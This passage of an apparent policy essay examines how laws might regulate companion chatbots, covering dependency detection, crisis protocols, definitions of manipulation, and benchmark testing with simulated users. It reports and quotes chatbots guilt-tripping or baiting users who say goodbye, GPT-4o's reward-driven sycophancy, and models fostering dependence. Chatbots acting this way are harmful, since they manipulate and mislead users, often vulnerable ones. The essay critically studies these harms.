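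The analysis would often be wrong as well. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Suppose that all of them are dependent, which is a high estimate, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of dependent users and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others. Among a million users, it would catch 1,350 of the 1,500 who are dependent and wrongly flag nearly 10,000 others, so only about one flagged user in eight would be dependent. On a companion app, the share of dependent users is probably higher, and more of the detector's flags would be correct, but nobody has published a reliable figure for that share.

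How much these errors matter depends on what the operator does after flagging a user. If it only asks whether they'd like to set a limit, 10,000 mistakes are a minor nuisance. The mistakes are serious if the operator locks users out or contacts their families, and the Replika case suggests that a sudden cut-off could also badly hurt users who were flagged correctly.

So the duty to behave well should come first, and it should cover everybody. To identify dependency, a regulator could ask for much less than continuous emotional surveillance. Operators already know how long and how late people use their products. They could let users set their own limits, and they could respond when someone says, "I want to stop using this and I can't." That statement is better evidence of dependency than most questionnaires provide, and the user has chosen to give it. This approach would miss dependent users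 who never say so. That seems acceptable for adults, since the alternative is a company assessing their feelings every night, although the balance may be different for a 12-year-old.

### When a user mentions suicide

A crisis protocol is a plan for what the chatbot does when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Legislators often put it in the same statute as the rules on dependency, but the two duties are largely unrelated. A person can be in danger during their first conversation with a chatbot, and someone who has depended on one for years may never be suicidal. The user's words trigger the protocol, so the operator doesn't need to profile anyone's emotional life.

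This is probably the least controversial duty in the field. Tobey and colleagues found it in all twelve state laws they compared, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. At a minimum, the operator must detect such statements and refer the user to a crisis service. Some states add other emergencies, such as eating disorders or threats of violence to others.

The duty should not depend on whether a product counts as a companion. OpenAI estimated that the same share of weekly users, 0.15 per cent, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million users, that is more than a million people a week on a general-purpose assistant. Even a simple product like the parcel bot could reply with the telephone number of a crisis line.

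A novelist who gets a helpline number while working on a sad chapter loses only a few seconds, so mistakes at this first step do little harm. Deciding what to do when the user carries on is harder. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require some form of escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon expects operators to base it on clinical best practice. Long conversations deserve particular attention because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, which is when a user in trouble may need them most.

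China's draft went furthest by requiring a human to take over whenever a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. It would be better to offer the user a human and let them accept or decline, except perhaps when a life is in immediate danger.

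Escalation also conflicts with New York's memory rule. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday, and again on Thursday in a new session. A good protocol would treat the second mention as more serious because of the first. But S9051B forbids the operator to use information about the child's mental health from an earlier session, which includes Monday's remark. The law leaves New York's existing rules on AI companions in place, including their crisis protocol, and an operator could argue that a separate safety system isn't a feature of the companion. Operators shouldn't have to rely on that argument. A one-sentence exception could let them remember signs of danger and use them only to get the child help.

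## Manipulation: telling pressure from ordinary persuasion

A man who talks to a companion character every night tells it that he has to sleep because he works in the morning. The character replies, "Already? I'll just sit here in the dark until you're back," and he stays for another half hour. The app has told him that it is software, and one late night is not dependency, but many people would still say that the app manipulated him.

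Ordinary persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh, while *manipulation* bypasses or exploits the person's judgement. This distinction is clear enough for everyday use, but a regulator assessing a transcript needs a more exact one, and philosophers disagree about cases very like those a regulator would face.

### Three accounts of one goodbye

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, which are open. A car dealership manager persuades her staff to work late if she explains that summer evenings bring in more customers, or if she offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens their jobs, because that leaves them only one acceptable choice. Either way, the staff know why they are staying, whereas victims of manipulation do not fully understand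 why they acted as they did.

By this definition, an open guilt trip is not manipulation, and the man can see that the reply is meant to make him feel bad. Susser and colleagues conclude that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has either faced pressure they could not resist, which is coercion, or acted on a bad reason, which people do all the time.

But he may not see why he is getting it. Susser and colleagues discuss the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, which are not hidden influence because smokers can work out roughly who put them there and why. If the alcohol lobby had paid officials to frighten smokers into drinking instead, the same pictures would be manipulative. The man may assume that somebody just wrote a clingy character. If the operator tuned the character to hold on to users because long sessions sell subscriptions, the purpose of the reply is hidden even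 though the guilt is not. The same sentence could therefore be manipulative in one app and not in another.

A regulator could hardly interview every user to find out what they had guessed. Susser and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a "manipulative practice" as a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not it works on a given user. But they also hold that somebody must intend the influence to be hidden, and intention is hard to find in a chatbot.

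Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, using a guilt trip as a counterexample. If manipulation had to be hidden, a trick would not count as manipulation when the victim saw through it, so whether someone had manipulated a victim would depend on how alert the victim was. Klenk also thinks that requiring manipulation to be hidden would encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

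Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence: trying to get a person to do something without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do it. The man may have a good reason to stay, for instance if he is upset and talking helps, but the reply doesn't mention one. If the operator chose that line because it keeps people in the app, the operator would have chosen it whether or not he had a reason to stay, so the line is manipulative, however obvious it is. Klenk accepts that the definition also covers parents who steer small children without explaining themselves, and that much manipulation of this kind is probably harmless. A law based on this definition would need a further test to identify the wrongful cases.

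*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on software that manipulates people without its designers intending it to, and sets out four dimensions that a definition could use.

| Dimension | Meaning | The man's goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour earns the system more reward in training | Present if the developer rewarded long sessions |
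| Intent | The system works out how the behaviour will serve some objective | Unknown without examining the model |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | The guilt is open, but its purpose may not be |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without it | Half an hour's sleep |

Carroll and colleagues find problems with each of these criteria. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the man might have lain awake anyway. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in a model, yet a definition without intent would include a system that did something manipulative once by accident. They think covertness is probably necessary, because someone who knowingly yields to influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The man fits neither description, because he knew about the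 influence and didn't much like it, but nothing stopped him from closing the app.

Legislators can still use the four dimensions to decide what evidence to collect. Training records are relevant to incentive, and transcripts and user studies to covertness and harm.

### What companion apps do when users leave

The man's story is invented, but such replies are common. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent contained a farewell. Among some of the longest conversations, the share was more than half.

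They then tested six popular companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them classified the results by hand. Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4 per cent contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

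To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then send it a prewritten goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
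| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

The paper reports increases of up to 14 times, which sounds enormous because people who got the neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. On average, the extra time was never much more than 80 seconds. People stayed because the last reply in the table made them curious or because several of the others made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. A company that counted only messages would have recorded all this as engagement.

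The guilt-inducing reply was the least effective of the five, perhaps because participants felt little responsibility for a character they had met 15 minutes earlier. They were also leaving when the researchers told them to rather than when they wanted to. Someone who had been attached to a character for a year might react quite differently. When the experiment was repeated with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, but that is little evidence of how it would work after a year.

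In a further study, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated the company behind it. On a scale of 0 to 100, their intention to stop using such an app averaged 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the needy reply, 74 after the grabbed arm and 43 after the curiosity hook. The risk of losing customers might therefore lead companies to drop the cruder tactics, but they would keep the curiosity hook, which is the most effective and barely bothers customers.

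De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, added that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. This gives some support to Susser and colleagues, since it suggests that awareness is a defence. It is also an argument for telling users about the tactic, though a warning may not help much months after they read it.

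### Judging conduct without a mind

The tests of companion apps show that the apps produce such replies and that operators stand to gain, but not that anyone intended the replies. De Freitas and colleagues therefore go beyond their evidence when they write that some platforms actively exploit goodbyes. Such replies could arise without an operator intending them, because users write many of the characters on Character.ai and language models learn from novels, in which lovers often beg someone to stay.

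Many laws, including California's bot law, depend on what somebody intended. If a language model produces a manipulative reply that nobody at the company asked for, a prosecutor may be unable to prove intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several places to look for it, including the designers' aims, the product's purpose and the foreseeable effect on users.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should rely on foreseeable effects and reasonable care. Courts already do this with people, whose thoughts they cannot observe, and with corporations, which have no single mind. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, for instance by treating a defendant who knew that his act was practically certain to injure someone as if he had wanted the injury. At other times they ignore intention and compare the defendant's conduct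 with that of a reasonable person.

Ayres and Balkin would apply both methods to AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would be liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Nobody could then lower the standard they must meet by replacing an employee with software.

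In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case about threatening messages, the US Supreme Court required proof of the sender's mental state. Prosecutors had to show that the sender had some understanding of how threatening the messages were, because the court feared that people unsure of where the line lay would otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that this reason doesn't apply to today's programs, which have no liberty to protect and do not hold back out of fear.

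Under this proposal, a court would consider whether a reasonable operator would have released a companion that answers goodbyes this way. Nobody would need to prove that the app's operator wanted to exploit the man's guilt. An operator could hardly call such replies unforeseeable now that researchers have found hundreds of them in a thousand test goodbyes.

However, foreseeability does not separate manipulation from persuasion, because a good argument also has foreseeable effects. If a woman describes her husband's violence and an assistant helps her plan to leave him, her departure is a foreseeable result. A court could presume that the program intended this and still not know whether it manipulated her. The objective standard removes the need to find an intention, but the law still has to specify what makes the influence wrongful, such as a false claim, a hidden purpose or indifference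 to the person's reasons.

Even if software can't hold back out of fear, its operators can. A company that doesn't know how much affection a court will think reasonable may remove warmth that its users value. Ayres and Balkin reply that the audience's interest in hearing something does not normally change the standard for the speaker. For example, a newspaper that knowingly publishes a damaging lie about a politician isn't excused because its readers wanted the story. This reply works well for lies but is less convincing when a user has chosen a melancholy character.

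*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It relies on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. Like Ayres and Balkin, Gervais and Nay would not make the software a legal person. Their approach might suit a companion chatbot that tries one tactic after another until the user stays, but it seems less suited to one that gives everybody the same sad message. Weighing factors case by case also gives operators little warning of what is unlawful.

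### What the system was optimised for

A regulator could also disregard the model's mental states and look at what the developer rewarded in training. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommends making this part of the definition of "purposefully manipulative", together with intent and covertness. Training records would be unusually concrete evidence for this subject. If they show that a model earned a reward for every message a user sent after saying goodbye, the regulator can explain the curiosity hooks without a theory of machine intention.

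Carroll and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on incentives alone. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it, and it may manipulate without an incentive because it is imitating its training text. An objective can also appear harmless when it is not, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

On 25 April that year, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI explained that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed this had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had felt that the model's manner was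 slightly off, but the company released it because the formal evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. None of those evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

Definitions of manipulation classify this episode differently. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the flattery was not manipulation, because nobody intended a hidden influence. Klenk's definition comes closer to covering it, since the praise did not depend on whether the user deserved it, but that definition still requires somebody with an aim. Carroll and colleagues' dimensions describe the episode best: the incentive was clear, the intent was doubtful, the influence was quite covert, and some people were harmed.

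The problem extended beyond one update. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with 1,604 participants, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal quarrel and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated its replies more highly and were more willing to use it again. A developer that rewards a model for replies users approve of will therefore tend to make it flatter them, even without intending to.

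When a company says it only optimised for user satisfaction, a regulator should take that as a reason to examine the chatbot's replies, not as a defence. In OpenAI's case, the most useful fact may be how quickly it withdrew the model. A company that removes a flattering model within days can much more credibly say it made a mistake than one that sees the same complaints and keeps the model running for a year.

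### How well chatbots persuade

None of this would justify banning chatbots from changing people's minds. In an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory explained their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds, but this was persuasion in the best sense because the model answered the reasons people gave.

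Personal information can make a chatbot more persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. In the debates where GPT-4 and the humans were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time when it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. Susser and colleagues think that targeting makes hidden influence worse, because a message can then exploit one person's weaknesses. But ordinary persuasion can also be tailored, as when a doctor chooses her words to suit a patient she knows is afraid of needles.

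The largest and most worrying of these experiments, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions alone increased persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. Both had a larger effect than personalising the message. The successful methods worked largely by packing the conversation with factual claims, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

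If a chatbot gives someone false facts, the person weighs reasons that do not exist, even if the chatbot never tries to make them feel guilty. Susser and colleagues treat nearly all deception as manipulation, which seems right in this case. An investigator who looked only for emotional language would miss this deception, so investigators also have to check at least some of the chatbot's claims.

### Three ways to write the law

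Legislators have tried a general ban with a high threshold of harm, a list of tactics, and a ban on whole types of output. Each approach could prohibit a harmless reply and would allow a harmful one.

| Law | An innocent reply it could catch | A harmful reply it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A bank's decoy bot poses as a confused pensioner so that a swindler reveals his account | "Don't go, I need you", to a tired man at one in the morning |
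| Washington, HB 2225 | "If it gets bad again, come back and talk to me, or ring this number" | "They'd stop laughing at you if you had the new trainers" |
| New York, S9051B | "I'm worried about you. Please tell your mum tonight" | A list of recent plane crashes, all true, for a girl about to fly to her father's |

Washington's rules on manipulation and New York's prohibitions protect only minors, so the person receiving the reply in those rows is a child.

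### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that its conditions are cumulative, so a regulator has to prove all of them:

- Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, or what the article calls "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
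- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, somebody takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the problem of intent, though the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) reduce it. According to the law firm Freshfields, they treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence, alter or control behaviour, or "objectively" aims to, while incidental manipulation may not count. Judging aims objectively is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend. The article also covers techniques that have the relevant effect without having it as their objective, and the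 Act's preamble adds that the provider need not have intended the harm.

The companion's reply to the man's goodbye meets the opening conditions fairly easily. An operator has put the companion on the market. "I'll just sit here in the dark" is false, because the character does not sit anywhere, so the technique is arguably deceptive even if nobody designed it to manipulate. The man also made a decision he would not otherwise have made. It is less clear that the reply impaired his ability to make an informed decision, because he knew the time and when he had to get up.

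The case almost certainly fails on harm, because losing half an hour's sleep is not significant harm. The preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time, so a companion that did this every night until the man lost his job might break the law. But a regulator would then have to prove that the replies caused the job loss, which is as hard as proving that a chatbot caused someone's loneliness.

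The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's purpose as preserving people's ability to make their own decisions. The ban's threshold, however, depends on how badly the decision turns out. An app that persuades a million people to sleep half an hour less may interfere with many decisions without seriously harming anyone. The threshold is still understandable, because the ban carries the Act's heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

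It also makes the innocent examples rather far-fetched. The bank's decoy deceives the swindler, steers him into a decision he would not otherwise have made and costs him money. On a literal reading it meets every condition, though a court would surely find a way to excuse it.

A neighbouring rule, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, whether or not they use a special technique. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the threshold of harm is the same. It is doubtful that ordinary loneliness counts as a "specific social situation".

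### Washington's list

The Washington State Legislature took the opposite approach and described particular tactics. If the operator of a companion chatbot knows that a user is a minor, or directs the chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The law gives eight examples:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship;
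- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic relationship;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
- output designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging minors to keep things from their parents or other trusted adults;
- statements designed to discourage breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
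- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

The rule on goodbyes fits the man's exchange, except that he is an adult. If a companion chatbot did the same to a 15-year-old, an investigator could prove a violation from two lines of transcript, without evidence of harm or of anyone's purpose. Operators also know exactly what to test for and remove.

But the tactic the legislature described most precisely is the less effective one. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the needy reply kept people for about 42 seconds and the curiosity hook for 98. A hook such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" simulates no distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment. It might count as a statement designed to discourage breaks, or fall under the law's general wording, since the listed tactics are only examples. Either argument is harder to win than a case about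 guilt, so a well-advised operator could replace needy replies with curiosity hooks and keep users longer.

Only some of the examples also include the word "designed". A regulator would have to prove the purpose of excessive praise, but not of simulated guilt. Flattery like GPT-4o's could therefore fall outside the definition, because nobody designed it to create attachment. A drafter who wanted to avoid disputes about intent could replace "designed to" with "likely to".

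The list also covers only techniques that serve a relationship with the chatbot. It includes a character that needs a gift to stay friends, but not one that uses a child's shame about his shoes to sell him trainers, because the sale doesn't change the relationship. The rule against prompting a user to return, by contrast, is too broad. A frightened teenager who has just been given a crisis number may do better if she also feels welcome to come back, but the law doesn't distinguish inviting her back from luring her back with a notification at bedtime.

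### New York's types of output

The New York State Senate's S9051B prohibits certain kinds of reply to minors, including flattery, sycophancy, and output framed as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals. The law does not require harm, a particular purpose or a relationship, and it covers nearly every chatbot. It would therefore have applied to the sycophantic GPT-4o, which the other two laws would probably not have covered.

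A rule against emotional appeals also prohibits some of the best things a chatbot can write to a child. If a girl mentions that she has been cutting herself, "I'm worried about you. Please tell your mum tonight" appeals to her feelings. It also suggests that the system has human emotions, which the law prohibits separately. An operator could have the chatbot recite a helpline number, but a warmer reply may be more likely to persuade her to get help. An exception for encouraging a child to get help would solve this.

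The law does not define flattery or sycophancy, and neither can be identified from the words alone. "This is the best essay you've written" is flattery only if it is false, so an investigator would have to read the essay and probably the earlier ones. It might be easier to test for sycophancy by giving the system the same bad essay many times and checking whether its assessment changes when the user claims to be proud of it.

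A rule that covers only manipulation through feelings or opinions misses manipulation that uses neither. Carroll and colleagues mention that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real crashes. A companion chatbot that did this to a girl before a visit to her father would express no opinion, flatter nobody and say only true things. The rule would probably also miss the curiosity hook, since a promise to say one more thing is hardly an emotional appeal.

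Another of the law's prohibitions comes closer to the real problem because it covers output that optimises engagement, but only where that output overrides the system's safety guardrails. If a companion chatbot has no guardrail on how it responds to goodbyes, there is nothing to override, so an operator takes on legal risk by adding one.

A narrower rule could deal with goodbyes better than any of these laws. Once a user says they are leaving, the operator would have to let the conversation end, unless the user may be in danger or has left something unfinished, such as a form they haven't sent. This would cover appeals to guilt or curiosity as well as the grabbed arm. It could protect adults too, because it would not take away anything they had asked for. It would not require proof of intent or harm, and an affectionate "Sleep well, talk soon" would remain lawful. Flourish's 200 harmless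 replies suggest that operators can comply.

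## Testing a system for the behaviours that bring duties

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to goodbyes from Flourish, and all were harmless. That is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the app never manipulates anybody. If 1.5 per cent of its replies were manipulative, a sample of 200 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The goodbyes also came from a language model after four messages, so the result is weak evidence of how an app would reply to a teenager who has talked to a character for a year. An operator that wants to comply with the law, or a regulator that suspects it hasn't, needs a more careful test.

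### Setting up the test

Washington's law covers, for example, a companion app that makes a 15-year-old feel guilty for leaving. To test an app for this behaviour, the tester should first record exactly which product is being tested, including the model version, system prompt, persona, memory settings and filters. A change to any of these can change the result. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, a persona paragraph describing a shy young person did so. California's default for children is no memory, but someone can change that setting, so the tester needs results with memory on and with it off.

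Public benchmarks usually can't test finished chatbots systematically. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for manipulative design but could not do so systematically for finished chatbots, because companies keep their system prompts private. An operator can test its own product with the system prompt, and so can a regulator that has the power to demand documents.

The tester then writes the scenarios and decides in advance what will count as a failure. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its four invented users an ordinary reason to start talking, because attachment often grows out of ordinary use. Jamie, a student, asks about homework, and Ray, a recently widowed retiree, makes small talk. A language model plays the user. In some conversations it follows instructions to act steadily more attached, until the user treats the relationship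 with the chatbot as one of the most important in their life. In the control conversations, the same user stays detached. Without these controls, a tester couldn't distinguish a chatbot that is clingy with everybody from one that becomes clingy when the user does.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) uses a finer comparison. Its scenarios branch into matched versions that differ in one thing the simulated teenager does, such as how they respond to an offer of help. Each version runs with and without a system prompt written for teenage users, so an operator that relies on such a prompt could check whether it works. The goodbye test should include a short chat, a very long one and a series of sessions spread over simulated weeks.

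Testing with simulated users is inexpensive and avoids exposing lonely children to a product that may harm them. But the simulated users have to be believable, and Singh and colleagues found that smaller models tended to break character. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated both sides of 290 conversations and gave the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 3.47 for the chatbots.

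Testers can then use adult volunteers to check whether the measured behaviour affects real people. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 adults talk for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those who talked to the version that behaved more like a human rated it 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, and the others rated theirs 3.25.

Another language model usually grades the replies, following written definitions. People should grade a sample of the same replies without seeing the model's grades. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the model graders agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, report that most experts on a panel agreed with the model grader in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. That rate is respectable for comparing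 models, but it is too low for a regulator to fine anyone based on the model's grades alone, so a person should read every transcript that might become evidence.

Finally, the operator has to repeat the test whenever it changes the product or its supplier changes the underlying model. OpenAI's formal evaluations missed the sycophancy in its April 2025 update because none of them measured it. Running a fixed set of scenarios about flattery and goodbyes before every release costs little and might catch a similar problem.

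### What the benchmarks have found

Ibrahim and colleagues tested four models for 14 human-like behaviours, including claims to have a body or feelings. The models behaved similarly. All of them validated the user and called themselves "I" in more than half of their messages. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so a test with one question and one answer would have missed those appearances. But a high score isn't evidence of harm, because the list includes harmless behaviours such as saying "I".

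*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests chatbots with 368 standalone prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companionship, such as a user telling the chatbot that nobody else understands them. All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, yet it was among the least likely to set boundaries when users were lonely or grieving. OpenAI's o3-mini did better with those vulnerable users. A single overall score would hide this difference, which matters to a regulator concerned with vulnerable people. *INTIMA* also counts follow-up questions as a way of retaining the user, although good listeners ask them too.

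DarkBench used prompts that Kran and colleagues wrote to provoke manipulative patterns, so its results are not the rates in ordinary use. On average, its graders found a manipulative pattern in 48 per cent of replies. The rate was lowest for sycophancy, at 13 per cent, and highest for "sneaking", at 79 per cent. Sneaking means changing the meaning of a text that the user asked the chatbot to summarise or rephrase. The rate for "user retention", which means trying to foster a sense of friendship, was 77 per cent.

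Singh and colleagues scored eight models from 0, for keeping boundaries, to 3, for actively reinforcing the user's attachment. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of xAI's Grok. Another Grok model, when a user began handing decisions over to it, replied, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." Six of the eight models became significantly more reinforcing when the user humanised the chatbot, grew attached to it and came to depend on it in the same conversation. Large and small models from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that the company's training choices matter more than model size.

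ImpactBench, co-written by Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in the 1997 debate, is much broader. It combines 809 measures of good and bad conduct from 26 benchmarks, on subjects from learning to personal finance. Ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1 per cent.

| Benchmark | Exchanges per conversation | Conversations per model | Model graders |
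|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | 1 | 660 | 3 |
| Kaffee and colleagues | 1 | 368 | 1 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 5 | 960 | 3 |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | 6 | 4,854 | 1 |
| Singh and colleagues | Up to 12 | 100 | 2 |

All five tested general-purpose models, not companion apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) puts both through identical conversations, which it argues no earlier benchmark had done, with users at successive stages of a suicidal crisis. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives each simulated user a psychological vulnerability and an aim for the conversation, and rates, among other things, whether the chatbot encourages or allows unhealthy dependence. These designs are closer to what companion laws require because they focus on the people most likely to come to harm.

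### How many conversations are enough?

If a tester runs 300 independent conversations and finds no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This is because, at a true rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 conversations without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A 1 per cent rate would mean about 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

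For large tests there is a shortcut, which is to divide three by the number of clean conversations. The exact figures are:

| Conversations without a failure | The true rate could still be | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 390,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Published tests are often as small as those in the top two rows once their conversations are divided by model and by what is being tested. ImpactBench has 48,540 conversations, but only six for each combination of measure and model. Singh and colleagues ran 20 for each combination of model and type of pressure. Samples this small are fine for comparing models across many measures, but they can't show that a product almost never behaves in a particular way.

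The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Kran and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' replies so that others could reproduce their results. With that setting, sending the same prompt 300 times would mostly produce the same reply, which amounts to one trial.

A small chance of a bad reply at each turn adds up over a long conversation. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a bad reply at each turn. Over 200 turns, which a heavy user might reach in a few evenings, the chance of no bad replies is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37 per cent. About 63 per cent of such conversations would therefore contain at least one.

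That calculation treats turns as independent, which they probably aren't. The model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one, so once its character has claimed to be lonely, later replies may keep up the claim. Ibrahim and colleagues found that one human-like reply made another more likely in the next turn. If bad replies came in runs of ten, at the same average rate, only about 10 per cent of the 200-turn conversations would contain any, but the people in those conversations would get ten or more.

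The failure rate may also rise as the conversation continues. In the trials by Singh and colleagues, when users applied all three kinds of pressure, Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting that it was like a person rose by about a third of a point per turn, while the two Claude models' scores stayed flat. If a chatbot's failure rate were 0.5 per cent for the first 12 turns and 2 per cent after that, about 98 per cent of 200-turn conversations would contain a failure, and a 12-turn test would not detect the increase. Testers should therefore run some conversations at full length and report how many contained a failure, as well as the rate per reply.

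### What one bad reply proves

If an operator tests its app with 10,000 simulated teenagers and the character begs one of them to stay, how serious that is depends on the wording of the law.

| Law | What the case turns on | One bad reply in 10,000 | No bad replies in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | Whether the operator provided a feature that generates a banned output | Close to proof that the feature exists | No defence if a real child gets such a reply |
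| Washington and Colorado | Whether the operator took reasonable measures | A reason to examine what the operator did next | Good evidence of care, if the test was realistic |
| Connecticut | Whether a harmful capability was reasonably foreseeable | Strong evidence from then on | Weak evidence, if others can elicit the behaviour |

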